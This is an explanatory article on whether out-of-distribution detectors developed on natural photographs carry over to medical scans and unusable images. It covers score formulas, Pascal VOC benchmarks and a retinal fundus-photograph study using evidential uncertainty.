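# Out-of-Distribution Detection on Medical Scans and Low-Quality Images: Do Methods from Natural Photographs Transfer?

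## What out-of-distribution detection is, and what it means for a detector to transfer

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input differs so much from a model's training data that nobody should rely on the model's answer. An image classifier must assign every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that labels a selfie as a dish. A classifier that grades diabetic eye disease will also assign a grade to a chest X-ray, or to an eye photograph too blurred for any doctor to read. An OOD detector works alongside the classifier and flags such images so that a person can look at them or retake them.

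The classifier's own confidence is often high in these cases. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Researchers have since developed dozens of detectors, most of them designed and ranked on everyday photographs. Whether they still work on medical images depends on what each one computes and the assumptions behind it.

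### Features, logits and probabilities

A classification network first reduces the pixels of an image to a list of numbers, often several hundred, which summarise what its earlier layers have extracted. These numbers are the penultimate-layer features, here written h. The last layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

z(c) = w(c) · h + b(c)

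The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which serve as class probabilities:

p(c) = exp z(c) / Σ exp z(j), with the sum running over all classes j

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 6, −4 and −5.

A detector computes a score from some quantity in this chain and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Papers differ on whether a high score means in-distribution or out-of-distribution; in every formula below, a higher score marks an image as more likely to be out-of-distribution. All six scores are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. Four are confidence-based, since they use the logits or probabilities, and the other two are feature-based.

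### Scores from the class outputs

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, turned upside down:

s = 1 − max p(c)

The method assumes that a network's top probability tends to be lower for foreign images than for familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished this from the claim that the probability accurately measures how likely the network is to be right, which the method does not require. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, and showed it photographs of scenes. The average top probability for the scenes was still 72%, yet a scene received a lower top probability than a CIFAR-10 test picture about 95% of the time. With handwritten digits as training data and typeface letters as outliers, that figure fell to 85%.

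Entropy uses the whole list of probabilities:

s = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Entropy is largest when the probability spreads evenly over the classes, so using it for detection assumes that out-of-distribution images produce a more even spread than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from an even spread, which is a constant minus the entropy. In practice entropy adds little, because the results from this divergence correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

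Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, went back one step, to the logits. The softmax discards their overall level, and that level may carry information. Their energy score keeps it:

s = −T log Σ exp(z(c)/T)

T is a constant called the temperature, usually set to 1. When one class dominates, the energy is roughly the largest logit with its sign reversed. The assumption is that training a classifier lowers the energy of familiar images, so that foreign images keep a higher energy. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Over six sets of outliers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures, using energy instead of the softmax score cut the average share of outliers accepted from 51% to 33%. Across all thresholds, however,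 the softmax score was still better at separating textures and house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures.

ODIN, the method of Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the softmax and alters what goes into it. It first divides the logits by a large temperature:

p(c; T) = exp(z(c)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

At T = 1000, a value the authors used, the exponentials are almost straight lines, and the top probability comes to depend on how far the top logit stands above the average logit instead of on the gap to its closest rival. ODIN then shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top probability:

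x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log max p(c; T)), with the gradient ∇ taken over the pixels

The altered image x′ goes through the network again, and the score is one minus its top probability at temperature T. The second step relies on the assumption that familiar images respond more strongly to the nudge than foreign ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and cropped pictures from another photograph collection as the outliers, ODIN cut the share of outliers accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%, again with 95% of familiar images accepted.

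The authors chose T and ε by holding out 1,000 images from each set of outliers and picking the values that worked best on them. They also report that the choice of tuning outliers seems to matter little. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, objected that knowledge of the outliers is often unavailable in advance. This objection is especially strong in a hospital, where the faults and diseases that matter most may be ones nobody has collected images of.

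### Scores from the features

Lee and colleagues proposed to leave the class outputs aside and ask how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. For each class c they computed the average feature vector μ(c), and for all classes together one covariance matrix S, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and in which directions. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

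s = min over c of (h − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

Multiplying by S⁻¹ measures distance relative to the spread of the training data, so a small departure counts for a lot in directions where training images hardly vary. The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, that all classes have the same covariance, and that out-of-distribution images lie far from every class. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to hope that the first two assumptions would hold, because they imply that the correct class probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax. But the converse is not true, so a trained softmax network need not have features that meet these assumptions.

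Their full detector also nudges the input pixels, as ODIN does, and takes a weighted combination of distances from several layers of the network. One test used CIFAR-10 as training data and images of house numbers as outliers. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the bare formula flagged 54.5% of the outliers, ODIN flagged 86.6%, and the full detector flagged 96.4%. A detector listed as "Mahalanobis" in a table may therefore be either the bare formula or the much stronger full version.

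Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption directly, and the features of their network failed a standard test of normality in every class. Their alternative makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds. It scales each feature vector to length one, u = h/‖h‖, does the same for every training image, and takes the distance to the k-th closest of them:

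s = ‖u − u(k)‖, where u(k) is the k-th nearest training vector

For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50. What remains is the bare assumption that foreign images land at some distance from the training images.

On the same CIFAR-10 network, nearest neighbours accepted 29% of outliers on average and Mahalanobis distance accepted 38%. With the network and formula unchanged, the share that the Mahalanobis detector accepted ranged from 6% to 83.5% across five sets of outliers, and was highest for photographs of places. When a detector is tested on only one set of outliers, as often happens in medical work, the result may depend more on the choice of set than on the detector.

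Another family of techniques makes several predictions for each image and measures how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through the same network many times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. An ensemble compares the outputs of separately trained networks. Test-time augmentation compares one network's outputs for slightly altered copies of the image, such as flipped or rotated ones.

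### A three-class example

Suppose a network has three classes and two features, and the training images of each class form a round cloud of unit spread. The clouds are centred at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 0). If the classes are equally common, the ideal logits for an image with features (a, b) are 2a, 2b and −2a. We can compare an ordinary image of the first class with an outlier whose features lie far from all three clouds.

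| Image | Features | Logits | Top probability | Energy | Squared distance to nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (2.5, 0.5) | 5, 1, −5 | 0.982 | −5.0 | 0.5 |
| Outlier | (8, 5) | 16, 10, −16 | 0.998 | −16.0 | 61 |

The outlier's softmax score makes it look even more familiar than the ordinary image, so a detector using that score accepts it. Its Mahalanobis distance, however, is well above the threshold of about 6 that accepts 95% of the training images, so a detector using that distance easily flags it.

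The softmax compares only the three classes and has no option for "none of them". If the outlier had to belong to one of the three clouds, the first would be by far the most likely. Energy also fails, because the logits grew with the distance from the clouds, and so does ODIN's temperature scaling, because the top logit is further above the average. The nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues would probably accept this outlier too, because (8, 5) and (2, 1.25) become the same point when scaled to length one, and (2, 1.25) lies well inside the first cloud. Two dimensions exaggerate this problem, since a real network has hundreds of directions in which a foreign image can stand out. An outlier with features at exactly (2, 0) would go undetected by all of these scores, whatever the image showed. An unfamiliar disease could cause this last problem, because it may differ from a familiar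 one in ways the network never needed to extract.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that this kind of overconfidence is general among networks built from ReLU units, a very common design in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by ever larger numbers makes the network's top probability approach 100%. They note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have an upper limit. It shows how a network can be confident about an unfamiliar input, but not how often this happens with real images.

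### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to give higher OOD scores to in-distribution images than to OOD images. The AUROC requires no threshold and, unlike accuracy, does not depend on how rare OOD images are. If 99% of images are in-distribution, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

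A clinic, however, has to choose a threshold. FPR95 is the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better. The two measures can give quite different impressions. In the comparison where ODIN did so well, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 95.3%, which looks nearly perfect, but an FPR95 of 34.7%. At those rates, in a batch of 1,000 images containing 20 outliers, the detector would catch about 13 outliers, miss about 7, and wrongly flag 49 in-distribution images.

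The meaning of FPR95 depends on which images count as the "positives", and values under the two conventions are not interchangeable. Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as the positives, which gives the meaning above. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detectors on photographs, counts OOD images as the positives. Read literally, its definition makes FPR95 the share of in-distribution images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

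Some medical studies instead report a detection rate, the share of outliers that the detector flags at one fixed threshold. If that threshold accepts 95% of good images, the detection rate is 100% minus the FPR95. Otherwise, readers need to know the share of good images flagged at the same threshold to judge the detection rate, since a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%. A detector that flags 60% of outliers is useful if it flags 5% of good images, but no better than random guessing if it also flags 60% of good images.

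### What can change in an image

A semantic shift is a change from the training data in what an image shows, such as a disease absent from training. A covariate shift is a change in how the image looks that leaves the correct label the same, such as a different scanner, a different stain, or smoke in front of the camera. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) formally defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), that leaves the relation between input and label, P(Y|X), unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes. A driving system faces a semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle and a covariate shift when it encounters familiar objects at night.

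Researchers working on photographs mostly want detectors to react to semantic shift alone. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution because a dog classifier should still call it a dog, so their "full-spectrum" tests count flagging it as an error. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark for medical images, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors should flag covariate shift too, because medical training sets are often small and a model may not cope with a new scanner. They therefore test whether a detector can tell covariate-shifted images from ordinary ones. Because the two benchmarks score the same flag in opposite ways, a method could look better or worse on scans than on photographs for that reason alone.

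Benchmarks also sort outliers by difficulty. Near-OOD images resemble the training data but contain something new, while far-OOD images are of a different kind. *OpenOOD* (2022), the earlier version of the photograph benchmark, defined near-OOD by semantic shift only and far-OOD by an additional, obvious covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues found that definition too ambiguous for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, so they grouped the outlier sets by how hard they were for existing detectors. This is practical, but it means that near-OOD sets are harder on ImageNet by construction.

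Two ways of imaging the retina illustrate these terms in medicine. A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, which appears as a reddish disc with branching blood vessels. Optical coherence tomography (OCT) uses light to image a cross-section of the same tissue, usually shown as thin grey layers. For a model trained on fundus photographs, a fundus photograph of a retinal disease absent from the training data is near-OOD, while an OCT scan is far-OOD, even when it comes from the same eye with the same disease.

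That last case fits the two-way division poorly. The label has not changed, so the OCT scan would strictly be a covariate shift. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection using the example of a chest X-ray classifier. A low-contrast X-ray and a CT slice of the same lung disease would both be covariate shifts, but the classifier has a fair chance of getting the X-ray right and no chance with the CT slice. The paper adds a third category, contextual shift, for images made with the wrong technique or showing the wrong part of the body. It leaves image quality under covariate shift, which is debatable when an image is too poor for anyone to read.

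### Three meanings of transfer

A detector can "transfer" from photographs to medical images in at least three senses, and evidence for one may not support another.

Transfer can mean that the method still works when researchers refit it to medical images. They train a network on those images, compute the class averages or nearest neighbours from them, set the threshold on more images of the same kind, and measure how well the score separates outliers. Only the formula and its assumption carry over from the work on photographs. A hospital would most want to know whether a method transfers in this sense, and the answer can differ depending on whether a fundus classifier receives an OCT scan or an image of a disease absent from its training images.

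Transfer can also mean that the ranking of methods carries over, so that the best method on a photograph benchmark is a sensible first choice for X-rays. The ranking can change even when every method works tolerably well. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc methods and concluded that picking the top performers from photograph benchmarks is likely to give suboptimal results on medical data. But Zhang and colleagues found that no single method was best even across photograph datasets. Some change in ranking is therefore to be expected between any two datasets, and isn't enough to show that medical images are special.

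Finally, transfer can mean that a network trained only on photographs recognises medical scans as outliers. Success would show that the network can tell an X-ray from a street scene, which is a far-OOD problem, but not whether it could tell a readable X-ray from a ruined one. *OpenMIBOOD* does not test this kind of transfer, because its in-distribution sets are all medical. A study can also combine photographs with scans without testing it. The central retinal study uses the everyday photographs of Pascal VOC, a common training set in computer vision, as outliers for a model trained on fundus photographs.

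## Detectors trained on Pascal VOC photographs

Pascal VOC is a collection of everyday photographs built for a computer-vision competition (Everingham et al., 2010). Its labels cover 20 classes: people, six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep), seven vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike, train) and six household objects (bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa, television). Each labelled object has a box drawn around it. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) lists 47,223 objects in 16,551 training images, almost three per image.

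VOC photographs are the training data here, so a good detector accepts them, whereas in the retinal study they are the outliers and a good detector rejects them. Scores from the two settings are therefore not comparable.

VOC pictures often contain several objects and come with labeled boxes, so researchers have used them as in-distribution data for three tasks. In object detection, a model draws a box around each object and names its class. In multi-label classification, a model lists every class present in the image. In zero-shot detection, a model trained on images and captions receives only the names of the 20 classes. All three tasks need outliers that contain none of those classes, which can come from larger photograph collections. COCO, for example, labels 80 kinds of everyday object, and removing every test image that contains a VOC class leaves 930 images.

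### Virtual Outlier Synthesis for object detectors

An object detector needs an OOD score for each box instead of one for the whole image, because one street photograph can contain a familiar car and an unfamiliar moose. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to train such a score. A network that sees only familiar objects never learns where the familiar region ends. Real outliers would help, but somebody has to collect them and check that they contain nothing familiar. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) instead generates outliers during training, as feature vectors, which are much easier to generate than images.

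VOS stores the penultimate-layer features of 1,000 recent objects from each class. It fits a Gaussian to each class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, then draws 10,000 random points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely point from each, which lies at the edge of the class's features. The network's last layer turns this point into logits z(c), as it would for a real object.

The next step is a weighted version of the energy score:

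E = −log Σ w(c) exp z(c)

The network learns the weights w(c), which helps because some classes are much more common than others. A small extra network φ then converts the energy into an OOD score between 0 and 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−φ(E)))

Training adds a penalty to the detector's usual losses:

penalty = −(average of log s over virtual outliers) − (average of log(1 − s) over real objects)

The penalty is small when virtual outliers score close to 1 and real objects score close to 0. At test time, VOS computes s for each box without using virtual outliers and compares it with a threshold that accepts 95% of boxes from VOC test images. VOS is not a post-hoc method because it changes how the network trains.

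Du and colleagues tested VOC-trained networks on outliers from COCO and from OpenImages, another large photograph collection. The rival methods include Gram matrices, which compare correlations between features with those in the training data, and Generalized ODIN, a variant of ODIN that needs no outliers for tuning. All values are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
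|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 70.99 | 73.13 | 83.45 | 81.91 |
| ODIN | 59.82 | 63.14 | 82.20 | 82.59 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.46 | 96.27 | 59.25 | 57.42 |
| Energy | 56.89 | 58.69 | 83.69 | 82.98 |
| Gram matrices | 62.75 | 67.42 | 79.88 | 77.62 |
| Generalized ODIN | 59.57 | 70.28 | 83.12 | 79.23 |
| VOS | 47.53 | 51.33 | 88.70 | 85.23 |

VOS had the best value in every column and did not make the network worse at finding VOC objects, but it still accepted about half of the outlier boxes.

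The VOS paper also reports results for other sources of outliers with the same penalty. Gaussian noise unrelated to VOC features gave an AUROC of 85.98% on COCO. This improved on the ordinary energy score by just under half as much as VOS did, so much of the benefit may come from training against outliers of almost any kind. In a separate comparison, training on real outlier photographs from OpenImages gave 90.18%, slightly better than VOS.

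At a threshold that flags 5% of boxes from VOC images, Mahalanobis distance flagged less than 4% of the COCO boxes, which is worse than guessing. When Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks trained on BDD-100k, a set of driving photographs, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 84.92% on COCO outliers, compared with 77.48% for the energy score. The VOC result is therefore weak grounds for a hospital to rule out Mahalanobis distance, since it did not hold even for another set of photographs.

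### Problems with the object-detection benchmark

Du and colleagues checked the outlier images by hand to make sure they contained no VOC classes, and later studies adopted their benchmark. But in *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found people, parts of people and dining tables in the outlier sets. The original labels missed the tables because they covered only the spoons, glasses and food. If a VOC-trained network confidently and correctly labels one of these people, the benchmark counts the detection as an error, which raises the FPR95.

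Their other main objection is that AUROC and FPR95 ignore images in which the network draws no box. An object detector discards low-confidence boxes before anyone computes an OOD score, so a network's results don't worsen when it misses an unfamiliar object entirely. The ordinary VOC-trained network drew no box in 27% of the OpenImages outliers and 36% of the COCO outliers, and the VOS version drew none in 24% and 33%. The VOS result on COCO therefore describes only about two thirds of the images.

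Both problems seem to distort the absolute numbers more than the comparison between post-hoc scores, since those scores all use the same network and the same boxes. VOS used a retrained network, so its boxes differ somewhat.

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones, and sorted the VOC outliers into near and far sets. The near sets contain objects such as laptops, foxes and zebras, which resemble VOC's televisions, dogs and horses. They also measured the share of labelled unknown objects that a detector both located and flagged, which was about 14% on the near sets. For networks trained on driving photographs, whose outliers were more distant still, it was about 3% for most types of score and about 9% for feature-based ones. Near objects were easier to locate, but the networks mistook them for known classes more often. AUROC and FPR95 showed hardly any of this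 difference. Montoya and colleagues acknowledge that the new measure needs complete labels and can't give proper credit for flagging an unknown object that nobody labelled.

Du's doctoral thesis, *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), repeats the original results and the statement that the authors checked the outliers by hand. The thesis was examined in May 2025, a month before the criticism appeared, so it is not a reply. However, an appendix on outlier objects that the network ignores suggests that Du already knew about that problem.

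### YolOOD for multi-label classification

For a multi-label classifier trained on VOC, an image counts as OOD only if none of its objects belongs to a known class, so a photograph of a dog beside a lamp is still in-distribution. The softmax is a poor fit for this task because its class probabilities must sum to 1, even when an image contains several known classes. Multi-label networks therefore usually compute each class's probability separately with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

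*YolOOD*, by Zolfi, Amit and colleagues, builds such a classifier from YOLO, a widely used object detector. YOLO divides an image into cells on three grids, from coarse to fine. In every cell, the modified network predicts an "objectness" value o, which estimates whether the cell contains any known object, and a score z(c) for each class. During training, the target for objectness is 1 in cells near the centre of a labelled object and 0 everywhere else. A lamp in the background of a VOC photograph has no label, so the network learns to give it low objectness. Ordinary training pictures thus also provide examples of unknown things.

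To score an image, YolOOD multiplies the two probabilities in each cell and takes the highest product for each class on each grid. It adds these up over the three grids and keeps the total for the best class. With the sign reversed to match the other scores, the formula is:

s = −max over c of Σ over grids of max over cells of σ(o) · σ(z(c))

Suppose a photograph of a dog has a cell on each of the three grids with an objectness of 0.9 and a dog probability of 0.9. The total is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. A tomato might also get a probability of 0.9 for some class, but if its objectness is only 0.1 on each grid, the total is 0.27 and a suitable threshold flags it as out-of-distribution.

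The outliers came from two more photograph collections. Objects365 has classes such as lamp and tomato, and NUS-WIDE has classes such as toy, tree and whale. The strongest competing method was JointEnergy, which sums log(1 + exp z(c)) over all classes. The table gives results for networks trained on VOC.

| Method | FPR95, Objects365 | AUROC, Objects365 | FPR95, NUS-WIDE | AUROC, NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
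| Maximum softmax | 50.78 | 88.36 | 47.34 | 89.34 |
| Mahalanobis | 73.34 | 73.90 | 77.23 | 73.76 |
| JointEnergy | 27.90 | 95.37 | 20.19 | 96.53 |
| YolOOD, VOC's own boxes | 16.38 | 96.60 | 18.47 | 96.85 |
| YolOOD, automatic boxes | 18.37 | 96.10 | 21.24 | 96.29 |

For datasets that have class labels but no boxes, another model, Grounding DINO, finds the named objects and draws the boxes automatically. With these boxes, YolOOD was slightly worse than JointEnergy on NUS-WIDE, although Zolfi and colleagues write that YolOOD outperforms every baseline. YolOOD's advantage on Objects365 is large with either set of boxes.

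These values look far better than those for VOS, but the two sets of results aren't comparable. YolOOD scores whole images and VOS scores boxes, the outliers differ, and the YolOOD network was trained on COCO before VOC. It is also unclear how well the idea would work on medical images. Everyday photographs contain many unlabelled objects, while the background of a fundus photograph is mostly retina, so the network would probably learn less about unknown objects from it.

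### Zero-shot detection with image-text models

CLIP is a model trained on images paired with text. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a dog should land close to the phrase "a photo of a dog". To use it with VOC, researchers encode one such phrase for each of the 20 classes and compare the image vector I with each text vector T(c):

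p(c) = exp(cos(I, T(c))/τ) / Σ exp(cos(I, T(j))/τ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is a temperature. This method, called maximum concept matching, uses 1 − max p(c) as the OOD score. The score is the same as the maximum softmax score except that the class descriptions replace a trained last layer.

This setup does not use VOC for training, so "in-distribution" means only that a class is on the list of names. CLIP's training data may well include many pictures of the supposed outliers. *ICONIC-444* (2026) makes this general criticism of current OOD benchmarks, because earlier exposure to similar images can inflate a pretrained model's results.

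Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, ask whether CLIP's earlier layers can improve the score. They average the highest class probability from each of several layers. To choose the layers, they score unlabelled in-distribution images with combinations of up to five layers, always including the last. They keep the combination whose scores are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of their histogram. The procedure uses no outliers or further training.

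With VOC's class names and a mid-sized version of CLIP, the results were as follows.

| Outlier set | FPR95, last layer | FPR95, chosen layers | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 10.51 | 2.19 | 97.93 | 98.92 |
| SUN (scenes) | 30.45 | 19.70 | 94.25 | 95.77 |
| Places (scenes) | 36.11 | 19.53 | 91.86 | 95.11 |
| Textures (surfaces) | 53.21 | 44.08 | 91.77 | 92.06 |
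| ImageNet-22K (many kinds of object) | 53.82 | 34.70 | 91.12 | 91.15 |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 57.10 | 41.60 | 89.02 | 88.09 |

Using the chosen layers lowered the FPR95 on every outlier set, although the AUROC fell slightly on COCO. On average, the detector accepted 26.97% of outliers, with an AUROC of 93.52%. A combination of two earlier methods, SeTAR and GL-MCM, did slightly better in the same table, at 26.74% and 94.56%, although Meza De la Jara and colleagues describe their own result as the best average performance. The improvement nearly disappeared with a version of CLIP that divides images into larger patches, where the average FPR95 fell only from 44.80% to 43.77%.

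### The outliers are photographs too

All the outliers in these VOC results come from photograph collections: COCO, OpenImages, Objects365, NUS-WIDE, ImageNet-22K, iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The results measure how well a method separates some everyday photographs from others. None of these experiments tested a photograph-trained network on an X-ray, an OCT scan or another medical scan, so they provide no direct evidence on whether it would flag one. They also don't show whether VOS or YolOOD would detect an unknown disease after retraining on medical images.

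An object detector trained on VOC photographs, such as VOS, might draw no box on a chest X-ray, and its published scores would not show this failure. Montoya and colleagues found that networks tend to miss objects very unlike their training data, and the ordinary network trained on driving photographs drew no box in 59% of its OpenImages outliers. Without a box, VOS would neither mislabel the X-ray nor flag it, because it computes a score only where there is a box. YolOOD always scores the whole image, so it would flag the X-ray if objectness were low everywhere.

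## A retinal-photograph classifier given OCT scans, everyday photographs and unusable images

For a hospital, the more useful experiment is to train a network on medical images and then test it on other kinds of images. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this with fundus photographs in *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification*. Their outliers included eye diseases absent from the training data, photographs too poor to use, OCT scans and everyday photographs from Pascal VOC. They compared their model, UIOS ("uncertainty-inspired open set"), with four older ways of measuring a network's uncertainty.

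### Nine known conditions and six sets of outliers

Wang and colleagues collected 10,034 fundus photographs from five eye clinics that used different cameras. Two graders labelled each photograph, and a retinal specialist with more than ten years' experience settled disagreements. The nine classes are normal eyes, tigroid fundus (a thinned pigment layer through which deeper vessels show), pathological myopia, glaucoma, retinal vein occlusion, retinal detachment, age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and central serous chorioretinopathy (fluid under the centre of the retina). The team randomly assigned 6,016 photographs to training, 2,008 to validation and 2,010 to testing.

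The team fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on the fundus photographs. ResNet-50 is usually pretrained on ImageNet, so this network had probably already been trained on everyday photographs. The team trained a standard version with a softmax output and a UIOS version with a different output and loss.

Two more test sets contain only the nine known conditions. One has 435 photographs from a public collection of the Joint Shantou International Eye Center (JSIEC), where several of the authors work. The other has 3,716 photographs in which the condition is at an early stage or hard to recognise. For example, some of its diabetic retinopathy cases show only microaneurysms, the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark the mildest stage. Some of its photographs of healthy eyes are slightly blurred or badly exposed.

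The outliers came in six sets.

| Outlier set | Images | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen diseases, five clinics | 1,380 | Six diseases, such as macular hole and retinitis pigmentosa |
| Unseen diseases, JSIEC | 502 | Twenty kinds of abnormality, plus blurred photographs |
| Unusable photographs | 1,066 | Fundus photographs ruined by severe opacity, mishandling or overexposure |
| OCT | 6,936 | Retinal cross-sections from the public RETOUCH collection |
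| OCT angiography | 304 | Images from a form of OCT that maps blood vessels |
| VOC 2012 | 17,125 | Everyday photographs |

The paper gives the number of OCT images as 6,396 in its results and 6,936 in its methods. The smaller number is probably a typo with two digits swapped, because two of the published detection rates for this set, 1.40% and 26.10%, are possible with 6,936 images but not with 6,396.

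### From evidence to an uncertainty score

UIOS builds on evidential deep learning, which *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced. A softmax classifier produces one list of class probabilities, whereas an evidential classifier produces a Dirichlet distribution over such lists, whose width is meant to show how much evidence supports the prediction. For example, five heads in ten coin tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 both suggest a fair coin, but the second result is much stronger evidence.

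The calculation starts from the network's output z(c) for each class and turns it into a positive amount of evidence:

e(c) = log(1 + exp z(c))

Adding 1 to each gives the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution, and their sum is S:

α(c) = e(c) + 1

S = Σ α(c)

The class probabilities and the uncertainty score follow from these, with K as the number of classes:

p(c) = α(c) / S

u = K / S

If the network's output gives no evidence for any of the nine conditions, every α is 1, S is 9 and u is 1, its highest value. Each condition then has a probability of one ninth. As the total evidence grows, u falls towards 0. Wang and colleagues also define a "belief" in each condition, b(c) = e(c)/S. The beliefs and u sum to 1, so u is the share of belief not assigned to any condition.

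The evidential score u is close to the energy score of Liu and colleagues. Since u falls whenever S rises, it ranks images in the same order as −log S, which is the energy formula with exp z(c) replaced by 1 + log(1 + exp z(c)). The evidential score is therefore confidence-based, like entropy, but it isn't post-hoc, because it requires a special form of training.

The first part of the training loss is ψ(S) − ψ(α(true)), where α(true) belongs to the correct class and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. It is small when most of the evidence supports the correct class. The second part penalises evidence for the wrong classes, with a weight λ that rises during training. Wang and colleagues added a third part:

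−log(b(true)/τ)

Here τ is a temperature that rises from 0.01 to 1. In the formula as printed, τ only adds log τ to the loss, which doesn't affect how the network's weights change. The remaining term, −log b(true), falls as the network assigns more belief to the correct class.

This third part greatly improved the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines the share of a class's photographs the model finds with the share of its diagnoses of that class that are right. Averaged over the three test sets of known conditions, F1 was 79.21% for the standard softmax network, 78.27% for the evidential network without the third part, and 87.21% with it. Wang and colleagues did not report detection rates for the network without the third part, so it is unclear which part of the loss helps detect outliers.

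None of the three parts uses an outlier, whereas VOS trains against virtual outliers. UIOS learns to produce evidence for familiar photographs, but nothing in its training directly requires it to produce little evidence for anything else. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) similarly describes models as "expected" to give high uncertainty on unseen inputs after evidential training.

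### How much evidence an image needs

Wang and colleagues set the threshold without using outliers either. They ran UIOS on the 2,008 validation photographs, all of known conditions, and noted which ones it misdiagnosed. For each possible threshold θ they calculated the share of misdiagnosed photographs it would flag (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of correctly diagnosed photographs it would flag (the false positive rate, FPR). They then chose the θ with the highest value of

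2 × TPR(θ) − FPR(θ)

The usual version of this rule, Youden's index, is TPR − FPR. Doubling TPR allows up to two extra percentage points of false alarms for each additional percentage point of errors caught. The result was θ = 0.1158.

With nine classes, an image passes only if 9/S is below 0.1158, so S must be above about 77.7. S is the total evidence plus one for each class, so the total evidence must be above about 68.7. Three made-up images illustrate this rule.

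| Evidence | S | u | Top probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for one class | 99 | 0.091 | 0.92 | Accept |
| 50 for one class | 59 | 0.153 | 0.86 | Flag |
| 35 for each of two classes | 79 | 0.114 | 0.46 | Accept |

The third image passes even though the network is evenly split between two diagnoses, because u depends only on the total evidence. Entropy would rank the second and third images in the opposite order. The penalty on evidence for wrong classes should make such splits rare among familiar photographs, but an unfamiliar image could still produce one.

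This way of choosing a threshold requires no examples of the outliers, so it avoids Lee and colleagues' objection to ODIN. But a threshold chosen to catch misdiagnoses may not suit OCT scans. Unlike FPR95, the rule also doesn't fix the share of good photographs that a detector flags, so two methods that follow it can produce very different numbers of false alarms.

### What each method flagged

The comparison includes entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, test-time augmentation and an ensemble. The ensemble combines copies of one network saved at different points in a single training run, which takes less compute than training several networks. These copies probably disagree less than separately trained networks would. The supplement to Wang and colleagues' preprint gives the percentage of each outlier set that each method flagged.

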